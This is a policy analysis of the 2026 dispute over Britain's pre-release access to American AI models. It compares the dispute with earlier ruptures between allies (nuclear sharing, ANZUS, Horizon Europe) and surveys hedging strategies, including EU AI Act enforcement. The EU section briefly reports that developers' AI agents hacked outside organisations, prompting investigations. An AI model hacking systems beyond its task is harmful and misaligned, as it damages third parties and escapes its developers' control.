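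A leader who expects this has more to lose than the country does. If holding office is worth V a year, cheating brings an immediate gain of T − R but loses V in every later year. It does not pay when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + V).

In their example, T is 4, R is 3 and P is 2, so ordinary permanent punishment supports cooperation only if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If office is worth 10 a year, the new threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, so even very impatient leaders could trust each other.

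That result depends on voters being willing to replace a leader who cheats. They do so only if they lose no more than (R − P)δ/(1 − δ) by it. With a discount factor of 0.9, they would accept a loss of up to 9. At 0.09, they would accept only about 0.1, so the result holds at that discount factor only in a country where voters lose almost nothing by removing a leader. If either country's leader is too hard to remove, the threshold goes back to 0.5.

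American voters are unlikely to remove a president over British access to AI models, but a president can easily replace an official. McGillivray and Smith say their reasoning applies wherever one person hires another to make decisions. By 20 November 2026, Trump had replaced the national cyber director, whose office reportedly made September's request about British testers. Nothing public connects his replacement to the request. His departure could have helped British officials if they had come to see him as the obstacle. But if October's reversal depended on an understanding with him, they would have had to reach a new one with his successor.

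Statistical work on hostile states supports the idea that new people can repair relations. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* found that a rivalry is much more likely to end when the domestic support that keeps one side's leader in office changes. As with alliances, the change in the interests behind the leader may matter most, and a new leader may mainly make it easier to abandon an old position.

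### Climate and military talks after August 2022

China's quarrel with the United States over Taiwan in 2022 allows a closer comparison, because Beijing stopped several kinds of cooperation on the same day and for the same reason. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, arrived in Taiwan on 2 August. Three days later, China's foreign ministry cancelled calls between regional military commanders, annual talks on defence policy and meetings about safety at sea. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation against illegal drugs, among other things.

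| Channel | Leaders agreed to resume | First formal contact afterwards | Well-known personal tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | November 2022, in Bali | November 2022, at the UN climate conference in Egypt | John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua |
| Military | November 2023, in California | December 2023, a call between the top generals | None comparable |
| Drugs | November 2023, in California | January 2024, a new working group | None comparable |

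Climate talks resumed after a little over three months, while the military and drugs channels took about 15 months just to get the leaders' approval. Kerry and Xie, the two climate envoys, had known each other for years and worked together before the Paris Agreement of 2015. They stayed in informal contact during the suspension, so they could resume at once when Presidents Biden and Xi gave permission. In November 2023 they produced the Sunnylands statement, in which the two countries agreed to start a joint climate working group and to cover all greenhouse gases in their next national targets.

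The friendship did not end the suspension by itself. Formal talks resumed only after the two presidents met, even though Kerry had publicly urged China to return to them. The friendship seems to have helped the two sides start useful work sooner once they had permission. It may also have helped persuade Beijing that the talks were worth restoring, though no public evidence shows how much.

A simpler explanation is that climate was a less sensitive subject. China could discuss methane with American officials without revealing anything about its armed forces, and a country that wanted to look responsible had little to gain by avoiding climate diplomacy. Beijing had more leverage over military talks because the Pentagon was eager to have them. Relations worsened when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

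The drugs channel makes sensitivity alone a less convincing explanation, because cooperation on chemicals used to make fentanyl involved no military secrets but stayed suspended as long as the military talks did. Washington badly wanted that cooperation, and Beijing objected to American sanctions on a Chinese police forensic institute, which Washington lifted when the leaders met in November 2023. Beijing appears to have withheld cooperation longest where it could get something in return, which fits issue linkage better than friendship or sensitivity.

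Military talks between the United States and China also faced a personal obstacle. The United States had sanctioned Li Shangfu in 2018 over Chinese purchases of Russian weapons, and he became China's defence minister in March 2023. China refused an American request for the defence ministers to meet that June, while the sanctions were still in place. China removed Li in October, and the two presidents agreed at a summit the following month to restore military talks. Relations improved after one person had gone, as in McGillivray and Smith's model, although both presidents had other reasons to want the summit to succeed.

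The climate talks continued after both envoys left, which is more informative than how quickly the talks had resumed. Liu Zhenmin replaced Xie in January 2024, and John Podesta replaced Kerry that March. Under the strict assumption of the two-person example, cooperation should have ended. Instead, the working group met in Washington in May, Podesta visited Beijing in September, and the two governments held a joint event on methane at the UN climate conference in November. They reached no new agreement on the scale of Sunnylands, perhaps because the new envoys had a weaker tie or because the American election was approaching.

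Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on his first day. Neither government has announced another meeting of the working group since. The talks therefore continued after both Kerry and Xie retired, while American policy stayed the same, and stopped when the policy changed. The two men had left their successors a working group with a list of subjects, so part of what looked like a personal tie had already become an institution.

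The drugs and military channels are the more worrying precedents for AI. An AI incident channel would involve national security, and Washington asked for one in 2026. If Beijing again wanted leverage in a dispute, good relations between the officials answering the calls might not keep the channel open.

### Staff movement among institutes and laboratories

Collin Burns's removal in April 2026 and Chris Fall's resignation in July offer a small test of ties between the American and British institutes. AISI still received Mythos 5 in June and GPT-6 Astra before its September launch. If British access had depended on a relationship between directors, one of these departures should have disrupted it. But AISI gets models from developers, so this is better evidence about access than about how much the two institutes' staff still tell each other.

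Staff exchanges could make such relationships less dependent on directors. A tester who spends a year at the other institute learns its methods and returns with contacts there. The American and British governments mentioned exchanges in both the 2024 memorandum and the 2025 technology deal, but neither government has publicly named anyone who went on one. Britain's 2024 partnership with Canada also provided for staff to work temporarily for the other side. Exchanges may be more common than is publicly known, since governments seldom announce the movements of junior staff.

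Britain has done more to build ties with the companies. In May 2024 the government announced that its institute would open an office in San Francisco, where it could recruit local researchers and work near the major laboratories. The institute has also hired people from those laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI.

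People have moved between the American institute and AI companies in both directions. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before joining the institute, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025 and then joined Anthropic. A former company researcher at the institute will know which internal tests a company probably ran, and a company that employs a former government tester will have a better idea of what the next evaluation will look for.

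The same job moves create conflicts of interest. A tester who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to embarrass it, and one who used to work there may be testing safeguards that a friend built. Requiring staff to disclose their financial interests publicly and to wait before taking certain jobs would reduce this risk, but a long wait would make government posts less attractive to people whom the companies can pay far more.

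Ties to a laboratory can also damage an official's relationships elsewhere. Burns's history at Anthropic reportedly damaged relations with the administration. A director trusted by every developer would be of limited use to the centre without the White House's trust.

No study has measured whether hiring from a laboratory gives an institute earlier or deeper access to that laboratory's models. Researchers would need to know when staff moved and when each institute received each model, but companies and governments keep most of the access dates private. The Mythos 5.1 case suggests that personal ties have limits, since AISI did not get the model at launch despite having senior staff from the industry and daily contact with Anthropic.

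## What do earlier ruptures between allies show about repair?

The 2026 dispute over AISI's access to new American models lasted about six weeks, but earlier breaks between allies lasted much longer. After the Second World War, the United States refused for twelve years to share nuclear weapon designs with Britain. It also shut New Zealand out of most military cooperation for about 25 years over a ban on nuclear ships. The European Union kept Britain out of its main research programme for three years after Brexit. Some cooperation continued in each case, and in the two American cases it was mostly cooperation that Washington still needed. Full repair usually came only after the stronger side had a new reason to want it or a separate dispute had ended.

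### How American and British nuclear cooperation broke down

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. It merged Britain's atomic bomb project, codenamed Tube Alloys, with the American Manhattan Project. Arneson quotes the terms in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum. Scientists working on the same research would exchange all information, but the two countries would share details of the design and operation of large plants only case by case, when this helped to finish the bomb sooner. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get after the war.

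Churchill wanted cooperation to continue once the bomb existed. In September 1944, he and Roosevelt initialled a memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, saying that full collaboration would go on after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On paper, this was much stronger than any of the AI arrangements, since neither government could end it alone.

But hardly anyone in Washington knew about it. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and when a British officer raised the memorandum two months later, American officials could not find their copy, although there was one among Roosevelt's own papers. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked London for a copy, and Churchill enclosed a photograph of the text in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Harry Truman's administration did not consider itself bound by Roosevelt's promises.

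In November 1945, Truman signed a new memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation". Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, thought this entitled Britain to American help in building plutonium reactors. Truman replied that the words covered only basic science and that nobody had told him they meant anything more. American officials worried about putting such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also thought they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, where governments were negotiating over international control of atomic energy.

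Congress settled the argument in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act. The act forbade Americans to pass "restricted data" on nuclear weapons to any other country, with penalties that included death. While legislators were debating it, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, which made sharing secrets with Britain look dangerous. Most legislators had never seen the secret wartime agreements, so they could not take the promises to Britain into account. The terms on which AISI regained access in 2026 are also unpublished, so a new official or a congressional committee may likewise make decisions without knowing about them.

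### What the United States still needed from Britain

Britain and the United States went on sharing uranium. From July 1946 they divided new ore equally, which left Britain with far more than it could use while the American weapons programme ran short. Attlee complained to Truman that the Americans were much more willing to cooperate on raw materials, which benefited them, than on sharing information that would benefit Britain.

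By November 1947 the United States wanted uranium ore enough to reopen negotiations. The resulting understanding, called the Modus Vivendi, took effect in January 1948. The United States got most of the available uranium, and the governments agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. Britain also gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used a nuclear weapon. Arneson admits that the United States shared less than Britain wanted, and gives the McMahon Act as the reason.

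Britain's bargaining over uranium ore only partly repaired its atomic partnership with the United States. The Truman administration needed the ore and so had a reason to negotiate, but Congress had made it a crime to share the atomic information Britain wanted in return.

In 1949 the United States proposed to make some of its bombs available if Britain cut back its weapons programme. Britain refused to depend on another country for such a weapon and suggested different terms. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, was among those who opposed a deal. The talks ended after police arrested another British physicist, Klaus Fuchs, for spying in February 1950.

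### Why cooperation returned in 1958

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, but this did not persuade the Americans to resume sharing. Four weeks later the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen device, and the congressional committee on atomic energy saw little that Britain could offer.

A sympathetic president was not enough either. Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, considered the McMahon Act a disgrace. He got Congress to relax it in 1954, which allowed a limited exchange of military information the following year. But in 1956 he withdrew an offer to share nuclear submarine technology after members of the atomic energy committee objected. That autumn he and the British government fell out badly over Britain's invasion of Egypt during the Suez crisis.

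Relations began to improve when Harold Macmillan became prime minister in January 1957. He and Eisenhower had worked together in North Africa during the war, and they met in Bermuda in March. The main change came on 4 October, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that they were falling behind. Strauss, who by then chaired the commission, visited Macmillan five days later. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower the next day, urging the two countries to pool their resources.

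In the *Declaration of Common Purpose* (American Presidency Project, 1957), announced in Washington on 25 October, the leaders called themselves "trusted friends of many years", and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. The leaders also put Strauss and Sir Edwin Plowden, the head of Britain's atomic energy authority, in charge of working out how to cooperate. Working with Plowden helped persuade Strauss to support sharing.

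Eisenhower made his promise two weeks before Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test on 8 November, so the test cannot have caused it, although he may have expected Britain to succeed soon. The test mattered more in Congress, which agreed to let the president share weapon designs only with countries that had already made substantial progress of their own. Britain was the only country that qualified. According to the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), Ministry of Defence official Joe Pitt-Rashid told the House of Lords in 2024 that Britain's status as an independent nuclear power was still the premise of the agreement.

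Officials were in a hurry by the spring of 1958. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* shows the president pressing to finish in mid-June instead of early July. Christian Herter, the under secretary of state, warned him not to let Congress learn that negotiations had begun until it had finished with the bill. Dale's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that American and British experts planned to start talking before the amendment was final, and that Macmillan thanked Strauss for his cooperation.

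Eisenhower signed the new law on 2 July, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. It took effect on 4 August, twelve years after Truman signed the McMahon Act. At a meeting that month, the Americans described nine of their weapon designs and the British described seven. One British scientist estimated that his side had gained two years of knowledge.

Sputnik best explains the timing of the agreement. Eisenhower had wanted closer cooperation since 1953, and Britain had had an atomic bomb since 1952, but neither had produced an agreement. The British weapons programme explains why Britain benefited and other allies did not. Personal ties had not been enough to get round the law before Sputnik, but they probably saved months in 1957 and 1958, because the leaders could agree on a plan within three weeks of the launch and had officials ready to carry it out.

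### Why the 1958 agreement lasted

The agreement has survived every change of government since, although the two sides depend on each other very unequally. Pitt-Rashid told the Lords that more material and equipment flowed into Britain than out of it, and that the agreement had saved Britain a lot of money. He said the Americans gained from British expertise and from having a separate group of scientists examine shared problems. Britain makes much the same case for AISI as a second team of testers. The nuclear example gives that case some support, because American and British weapons scientists found in 1958 that each side had solved problems that were holding up the other.

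Britain was still vulnerable to changes in American policy. From 1962 it carried out nuclear tests at the American site in Nevada. It had to stop in October 1992, when President George H. W. Bush halted testing there, although the agreement itself continued.

The U.S. and U.K. governments used to have to renew the part of their Mutual Defense Agreement that covers transfers of nuclear material and equipment, most recently every ten years, or it would expire. They removed the expiry date in an amendment that was signed in July 2024 and took effect on 14 November. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) counts ten amendments since 1958 and describes the whole agreement as now "enduring". IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) describes the removal of the expiry date as the most important change.

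With a permanent agreement, Britain doesn't have to ask for renewal at a bad moment, when an American president might demand something in return. But it also leaves fewer chances to scrutinise the agreement. Members of the Lords committee objected that Parliament would no longer review it every ten years, and Pitt-Rashid agreed to stop calling the change "housekeeping".

The governments will settle disagreements only by consulting each other, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*. The amendment did not create any court or arbitration panel. An agreement can evidently last more than 65 years without a stronger way to settle disputes, if both sides keep finding it useful.

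### New Zealand's suspension from ANZUS

Australia, New Zealand and the United States signed the ANZUS security treaty in 1951. Each promised to act if either of the others came under armed attack in the Pacific. In July 1984 New Zealanders elected a Labour government under David Lange, who had promised to keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons, so New Zealand could not get an assurance that a visiting ship had none. In February 1985 the Lange government refused a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan*.

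The United States cancelled joint exercises and reduced the military intelligence it shared with New Zealand. In August 1986 it suspended its obligation to defend the country. Lange's government put the ban into law in June 1987. No country withdrew from the treaty, and the United States and New Zealand each continued to apply it with Australia.

The journalist Nicky Hager reported in *Secret Power* (1996) that New Zealand's sharing of signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting communications, mostly continued despite the public quarrel. New Zealand shares this intelligence with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia as a member of the Five Eyes, and in 1989 it opened a new interception station at Waihopai. American aircraft also kept using Christchurch as their base for flights to Antarctica.

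The United States would have lost coverage of the South Pacific by ending one arrangement and a convenient route to its polar stations by ending the other. It could more easily do without New Zealand's small armed forces. As with uranium in the 1940s, the cooperation that survived is better evidence of what Washington needed than of its friendship with the other country.

Relations did not recover in the early 1990s, although the original quarrel should have been easier to settle by then. President Bush ordered nuclear weapons off American surface ships in September 1991. Ronald Reagan had left office, Lange had resigned, and the more conservative National Party had beaten Labour in an election. If governments direct their punishments at particular leaders, as McGillivray and Smith suggest, these changes of leadership should have restored relations. The dispute continued because the National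 Party kept the ban, which was popular and also covered nuclear-powered ships. American officials also did not want other allies to conclude that they could refuse such ships and keep the benefits of an alliance.

Neither side was in a great hurry to repair the relationship. According to a leaked American cable from 2004, some officials who had served under Lange thought that getting out of ANZUS had been one of the policy's attractions, because the alliance required military spending at a time when New Zealand's economy was in trouble.

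The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the United States a practical reason to work with New Zealand again. New Zealand sent special forces to Afghanistan that year and later ran a reconstruction team there. Towards the end of the decade, China's growing power made the Pacific more important to American planners. According to another leaked cable, the two countries fully restored intelligence sharing in August 2009. The cable also contains advice to officials not to acknowledge this in public.

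The two governments then worked openly to repair relations. In November 2010 Hillary Clinton, the American secretary of state, and Murray McCully, New Zealand's foreign minister, signed the Wellington Declaration, which provided for regular meetings of ministers and talks on military matters. The Washington Declaration of June 2012 provided for regular talks between defence officials. That September Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, eased a rule that had kept New Zealand's naval ships out of American bases. In November 2016 an American warship visited New Zealand for the first time in more than 30 years.

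New Zealand never repealed its ban, and the United States never formally restored its obligations under the treaty. Both declarations are statements of intent. The two governments rebuilt most of what they had lost without settling the question that had divided them. Washington and London could likewise agree on how to handle the next few AI model launches while each keeps its own view of who should test first.

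### Britain's exclusion from Horizon

Horizon Europe is the European Union's €95.5 billion research programme for 2021 to 2027. Countries outside the EU can pay to join as associate members. Britain and the EU agreed terms for this in their trade agreement of December 2020. But Physics World's *Delay joining the €95bn Horizon Europe programme puts UK science in limbo* explains that they did not sign the association agreement then, so it could be used as a bargaining chip.

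The EU used Britain's membership of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, in an argument over the Northern Ireland Protocol. This part of the Brexit settlement avoided a customs border on the island of Ireland by requiring checks on goods arriving in Northern Ireland from the rest of the United Kingdom. Britain did not apply the protocol in full and threatened to override it. A British minister complained to Parliament that the EU had refused to finalise membership, "linking it to the unrelated issue" of Northern Ireland (Parallel Parliament, *Horizon Europe*, 2023). The delay also affected nuclear research and Copernicus, a satellite programme for observing the Earth, according to Research Professional News' *MPs tell government to lay out steps for formalising participation*.

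British scientists could keep working with European ones. They could still apply for most Horizon Europe grants and join research teams, and the British government paid the winners itself. UKRI's *UK association to Horizon Europe and the UK Horizon Europe guarantee* (2023) shows that this guarantee covered successful applicants for the programme's first three years. But the guarantee could not replace all the benefits of membership, and Chemistry World reported that many researchers in Britain had lost grants and leading roles in large international projects.

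The clearest count of losses comes from the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists and withdrew 115 grants from researchers in Britain after a deadline of 29 June 2022 passed without a deal. Lab News' *NI trade row halts 115 EU research grants for UK* put the loss at up to £100 million. Fewer than 20 recipients stayed eligible by agreeing to move to institutions in the EU. The British guarantee replaced much of the lost money.

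Overall participation is harder to interpret. According to the UK Government's *Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes 2024 Minutes*, British officials told the EU at a meeting that year that participation had fallen significantly between 2015 and 2023 and was beginning to recover. But 2015 was the year before the Brexit referendum and six years before the exclusion began, and uncertainty may have put off some researchers and their European partners well before then. The officials also had an incentive to report an early recovery, because they were arguing that rejoining had been a success.

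In August 2022, Britain requested formal consultations under the trade agreement, but this did not get it into the programme. The EU knew what it had agreed to and preferred to wait, and consultations did not change that preference.

The obstacle disappeared in February 2023, when Rishi Sunak, who had become prime minister four months earlier, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, agreed new rules for Northern Ireland known as the Windsor Framework. Sunak also dropped his predecessors' bill to override the protocol. He belonged to the same party as they did, so a new leader helped without a change of governing party. He helped mainly because he was willing to settle the underlying dispute.

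The two sides still had to agree on a price, as Times Higher Education had predicted. They announced a deal on 7 September 2023 and adopted it on 4 December, and Britain became a member on 1 January 2024, according to UKRO's *Supporting the EU-UK Relationship*. That was ten months after the Windsor Framework. Britain did not have to pay for the years it had missed. It stayed out of the EU's nuclear research programme and decided to spend the money on fusion research at home.

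The Technology Prosperity Deal was explicitly tied to trade. The Horizon terms did not mention Northern Ireland, but the EU linked the two anyway, so leaving such a condition out of an agreement offers limited protection. Britain would probably have been better protected if the two sides had signed everything together in December 2020, because the EU would then have had to expel a member rather than delay a signature.

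### Comparing the three cases

| | US–UK nuclear weapons | ANZUS | Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until cooperation largely returned | 12 years (1946–1958) | About 25 to 27 years (1985 to 2010–2012) | 3 years (2021–2024) |
| What continued | Uranium sharing, limited exchange of information | Signals intelligence, Antarctic flights | Joint research, with Britain paying its own scientists |
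| Interests | Sputnik made British help more valuable | Afghanistan and China made New Zealand more useful | The Northern Ireland settlement ended the EU's reason to wait |
| Design | Secret promises failed, and US law blocked repair until 1958 | New Zealand's law remained, and non-binding declarations worked around it | Agreed terms did not prevent delay, but gave both sides a text to return to |
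| Ties | Leaders and officials sped up the last stage | New leaders did not end the dispute for two decades | Sunak and von der Leyen settled the linked dispute |

When cooperation returned depended mostly on the allies' interests. In each case, the stronger side had kept the parts of the relationship it valued and could do without the rest, and it changed its position when its interests changed. Ties between the two sides seem to have helped in the nuclear and Horizon cases, but only once a settlement was close. During the ANZUS dispute, intelligence officials stayed in close contact for more than 20 years, but this did not restore the alliance.

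Law strongly affected how long the breaks lasted, mostly by prolonging them. Eisenhower took five years to get the McMahon Act changed enough to restore nuclear cooperation with Britain, and succeeded only after the Soviet Union had launched a satellite. New Zealand's ban outlasted every leader involved in the original quarrel. The White House's request of September 2026 was informal, so officials could drop it without anyone else's approval. If Congress passed a statute restricting foreign access to advanced models, even a friendly president might be unable to restore AISI's access for years. British officials therefore have good reason to follow legislation in Washington at least as closely as opinion in the White House.

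All three of these ruptures were repaired, so they cannot show how likely repair is. Other arrangements between allies may have broken down for good and attracted less attention because of it. The three cases are more useful for showing what repair required.

### Why AI access is harder to repair

The United States and Britain had fought a world war together before they fell out over the atomic bomb, and New Zealand had fought alongside the Americans in Korea and Vietnam. Both pairs of countries shared many other interests, which limited the damage and gave officials reasons to keep talking. The American and British AI institutes can draw on the wider relationship between their countries, but they have existed only since 2023 and have little history of their own.

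The American government also owned the nuclear secrets it withheld and could share them once the law allowed, whereas AI models belong to companies. Even if the government lifts a restriction, a developer may decide that sending a sensitive model abroad isn't worth the trouble, particularly if it expects the restriction to return. But a company that finds British testing useful can also ask the White House to allow it, and nobody had a comparable role in 1946.

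The largest difference from these earlier cases is how quickly AI models age. When British scientists saw the nine American weapon designs in 1958, the information was still valuable, so they could still recover most of what they had missed. The British government could also replace many of the grants its scientists had lost. But if AISI misses a pre-release test, it cannot make up for it later.

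Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026. At that pace, an exclusion as long as Britain's from Horizon would cover more than a dozen models from one company. Even the six weeks between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the British announcement in October included several important releases. The number of launches AISI misses is therefore a better measure of a suspension than its length in weeks.

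Repairs that depend on long negotiations would come too late for many of those launches. Britain and the EU could take ten months to agree on money and paperwork after the Windsor Framework because their programme had years left. AISI would need access to resume within days of a political settlement. That is possible only if its secure computers, confidentiality agreements and contacts with developers remain ready throughout the suspension.

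## How are smaller partners guarding against another cutoff?

AISI can't go back and run a pre-release test it missed, so Britain has good reason to prepare for another American restriction, as do other countries that rely on American models. They have four main strategies: finding more partners, building expertise that others need, guaranteeing access by law, and developing AI capacity at home. Domestic capacity can reduce a country's dependence on the United States, so the country would lose less in another cutoff. Legal guarantees can do the same for models on general sale. Adding partners mostly spreads the dependence across more countries, because one American decision can cut them all off.

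### More partners

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, the day after Narayan announced the return of AISI's access. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on security standards that both countries can recognise and will share more information about risks, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. They will also set up regular exchanges on new capabilities and testing methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Their 2024 partnership already provided for temporary staff moves, so a promise to explore them two years later may mean few took place.

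On 12 November Narayan signed a statement of intent in Oslo with Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* covers more subjects than the Canadian agreement but only commits the ministers to exploring them. AISI and its partner body, AI Norway, would share good practice in testing and what they know about the risks of advanced systems. The two countries might also cooperate on computing infrastructure, new AI chips and military AI. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and any cooperation depends on available resources.

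Neither arrangement can replace access to American models, because neither includes a promise to provide it and neither Canada nor Norway has a developer comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic. Canadian and Norwegian testers would also tend to lose access at the same time as AISI.

Suppose there is a one in five chance each year that the United States cuts off any given partner. If it decided independently about Britain, Canada and Norway, the chance of all three losing access in the same year would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If a single decision covered all foreigners, as in June 2026, the chance would be 20 per cent, and having Canada and Norway as partners would give Britain no protection.

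Partners are more useful if Washington cuts off only one country. If that country were Britain, Canadian testers who still had a model could tell AISI what they had found, as far as their agreement with the developer allowed. But Canada would risk its own access by passing on findings that Washington wanted to keep from Britain, and the United States is also a member of the Five Eyes.

Britain's dependence on American models also affects which partners it feels free to choose. In September Norway and Finland launched a declaration at the United Nations on human control of advanced AI. It was supported by 22 countries, but not by Britain. A person familiar with the British government's thinking said the government feared that signing formal accords would alienate the White House, according to a Politico article that Mitk.am carried in Armenian. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thought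 Britain should have signed. He acknowledged that AISI's special access to American models was part of the reason for staying "in lock step with the United States", Hughes reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

Britain was strengthening its ties with the United States at the same time. The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* described a plan for Britain's military AI taskforce to work with the Pentagon's AI office. The Norwegian statement mentions the same taskforce, so Britain is adding Norway as a partner without moving away from the United States.

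### India's request for an assurance

In talks with Washington, India asked directly for protection against future cutoffs. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's electronics and IT ministry, described the talks on 25 June 2026, while the Commerce Department's order still kept foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. He said India wanted to use models such as Claude in public services and "we can't have abrupt cutoffs".

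Krishnan said the Americans explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue". *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, quotes no American official confirming this. Krishnan did not say who counts as a trusted partner, or mention a notice period or any remedy if access stopped.

In September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for organisations in the United States, so the assurance did not get Indian organisations access at launch. But India had feared something slightly different, which was losing models already in use. A government that has built a hospital booking system on a model needs that model to keep working, but can often wait a few months for its successor. A promise to keep existing services running would therefore be valuable to India but of little use to AISI, which needs models before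 anyone else uses them.

Krishnan was speaking at a summit in Washington on technology supply chains. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, told the same summit that trusted partners should specialise, and criticised countries that try to build every layer of their technology at home. Specialising makes economic sense if each country can count on the others, but the June order had just given them a reason to doubt that.

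### Expertise that others need

Britain hopes to make AISI too useful to leave out. On 30 November Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries as well as to AI companies. 10 Downing Street says the Budget put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber defences, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. AISI will receive only part of this money.

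Better testing gives American companies and officials more to lose by excluding AISI, which makes Britain's dependence on the US a little less one-sided. But AISI was already the best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard, when Washington asked companies to hold models back. Its expertise would also fade in a long cutoff. After a year without examining a new model, its testers would know mainly how last year's models failed, so Britain would have less to bargain with when it most needed it.

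Britain would keep collecting evidence during a cutoff that developers want about how criminals use their models, because this work does not depend on early access. Burnham told Parliament that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

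### Access backed by law

The European Union has gone furthest in replacing requests with legal duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains the procedure. The office first requests documents and other information, setting a deadline and warning of possible fines. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the developer to correct faults and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

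A company can turn AISI away without legal penalty, but it could face a large fine for refusing testers under the EU's rules. If the White House informally asked a company to keep its model from European testers, the company would have to weigh that request against the fine. But an American legal order like the one in June would put the company under two conflicting legal duties, and it might respond by withdrawing the model from Europe.

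The EU's power may also come too late to influence a launch. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But a Commission official later said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official's account is the better guide to what the office will do. On that account, the EU has a firmer claim than Britain to examine models on the market, but Britain's AISI can see models earlier when companies cooperate.

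The AI Office has used its power to request information. On 29 August it questioned developers about safety, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission did not consider what the companies had volunteered sufficient.

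Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers those incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but it covers tests in real-world conditions. By mid-October the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. It was still questioning the two companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). No model evaluation by the office has become public.

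Critics of compulsion say that the EU could lose the companies' goodwill by using it. Anthropic gave AISI unprotected versions of its models and internal documents, and may have found this easier because AISI cannot fine it. A company's lawyers are likely to be more guarded with an office that could penalize it for a flaw it admits, which is a serious concern for testing that depends on engineers talking freely. But goodwill has limits too, as the October inquiry shows, since the Commission had asked politely and thought the answers inadequate.

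Companies might also release models later in Europe, or not at all. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new model there because European regulation was too unpredictable, although that dispute was largely about data protection. No public evidence yet shows that the new evaluation powers have delayed a launch.

A company's threat to delay a launch matters more for a small market because the company has less to lose by carrying it out. If a company earns 20 per cent of its revenue in the EU and 4 per cent in Britain, launching three months late would put up to 5 per cent of a year's revenue at risk in the EU but only 1 per cent in Britain. This may be one reason Britain has threatened developers with a transparency law but has not passed one.

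### Capacity at home

Britain is also investing in its own AI industry. In November the government's Sovereign AI programme and the British Business Bank backed Fractile, which develops AI chips. The programme also gave money and computing power to Potential Sciences, a start-up that uses AI to design medicines. The Cabinet Office announced both investments. They could make Britain less reliant on foreign technology over time, but neither company would give AISI a substitute for the next version of Mythos.

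Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer quicker protection. No government can switch off a copy that already runs on a computer in India or Britain. Public services could fall back on one if they lost access to Claude, and AISI could test one without asking permission. Such tests would keep AISI's testers in practice, though they would not reveal faults in a model that Anthropic had withheld.

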